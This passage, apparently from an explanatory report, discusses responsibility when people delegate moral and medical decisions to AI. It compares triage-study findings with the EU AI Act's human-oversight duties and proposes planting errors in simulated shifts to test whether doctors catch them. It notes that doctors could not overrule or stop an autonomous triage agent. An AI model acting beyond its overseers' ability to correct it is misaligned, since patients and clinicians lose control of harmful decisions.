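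Feeling little responsibility does not excuse someone who had control. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give another person gave significantly less. Those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have chosen the AI because it relieved them of responsibility, or shifted responsibility to it afterwards to justify their choice. If accountability depended on how responsible people felt, people could escape it by delegating in either case.

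Responsibility may also extend beyond the user. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Nils Köbis, who worked on the delegation experiments, describes the user as the first of three layers of responsibility. In the triage studies, the people who set the thresholds and chose the training data made decisions that doctors did not know about and could not change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out the requirement for human oversight, is about what people can do rather than how they feel. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, so it would probably cover an agent like those in the studies if a hospital used one. The measures must be appropriate and proportionate to the situation. The findings from the triage studies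 show how hard some of them could be to satisfy:

| What the overseer must be able to do | What happened in the interview study |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Professionals thought the advice came from other doctors |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Many took contrary advice as a sign to change their decision |
| Interpret the output correctly | Five professionals mistook survival statistics for the agent's reasoning |
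| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Professionals could reject advice or take patients back, but could not overrule the autonomous agent |
| Intervene or stop the system | Professionals could not intervene in the autonomous agent's decisions |

The autonomous design, as tested, would be hard to reconcile with the last two requirements. The advice design lets the doctor disregard any recommendation, but under the law the doctor is also expected to understand the system and watch for automation bias. A hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

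These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

A questionnaire about felt control would be poor evidence that a hospital meets the requirement. A more direct test would plant errors in a simulated shift, such as the agent sending home a severely ill patient while beds are free. Researchers could then record whether the doctor notices the error, understands why the decision was wrong and corrects it before the patient deteriorates. If they also asked how much control the doctor had felt just before the error, they could measure how often that feeling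 was accurate.
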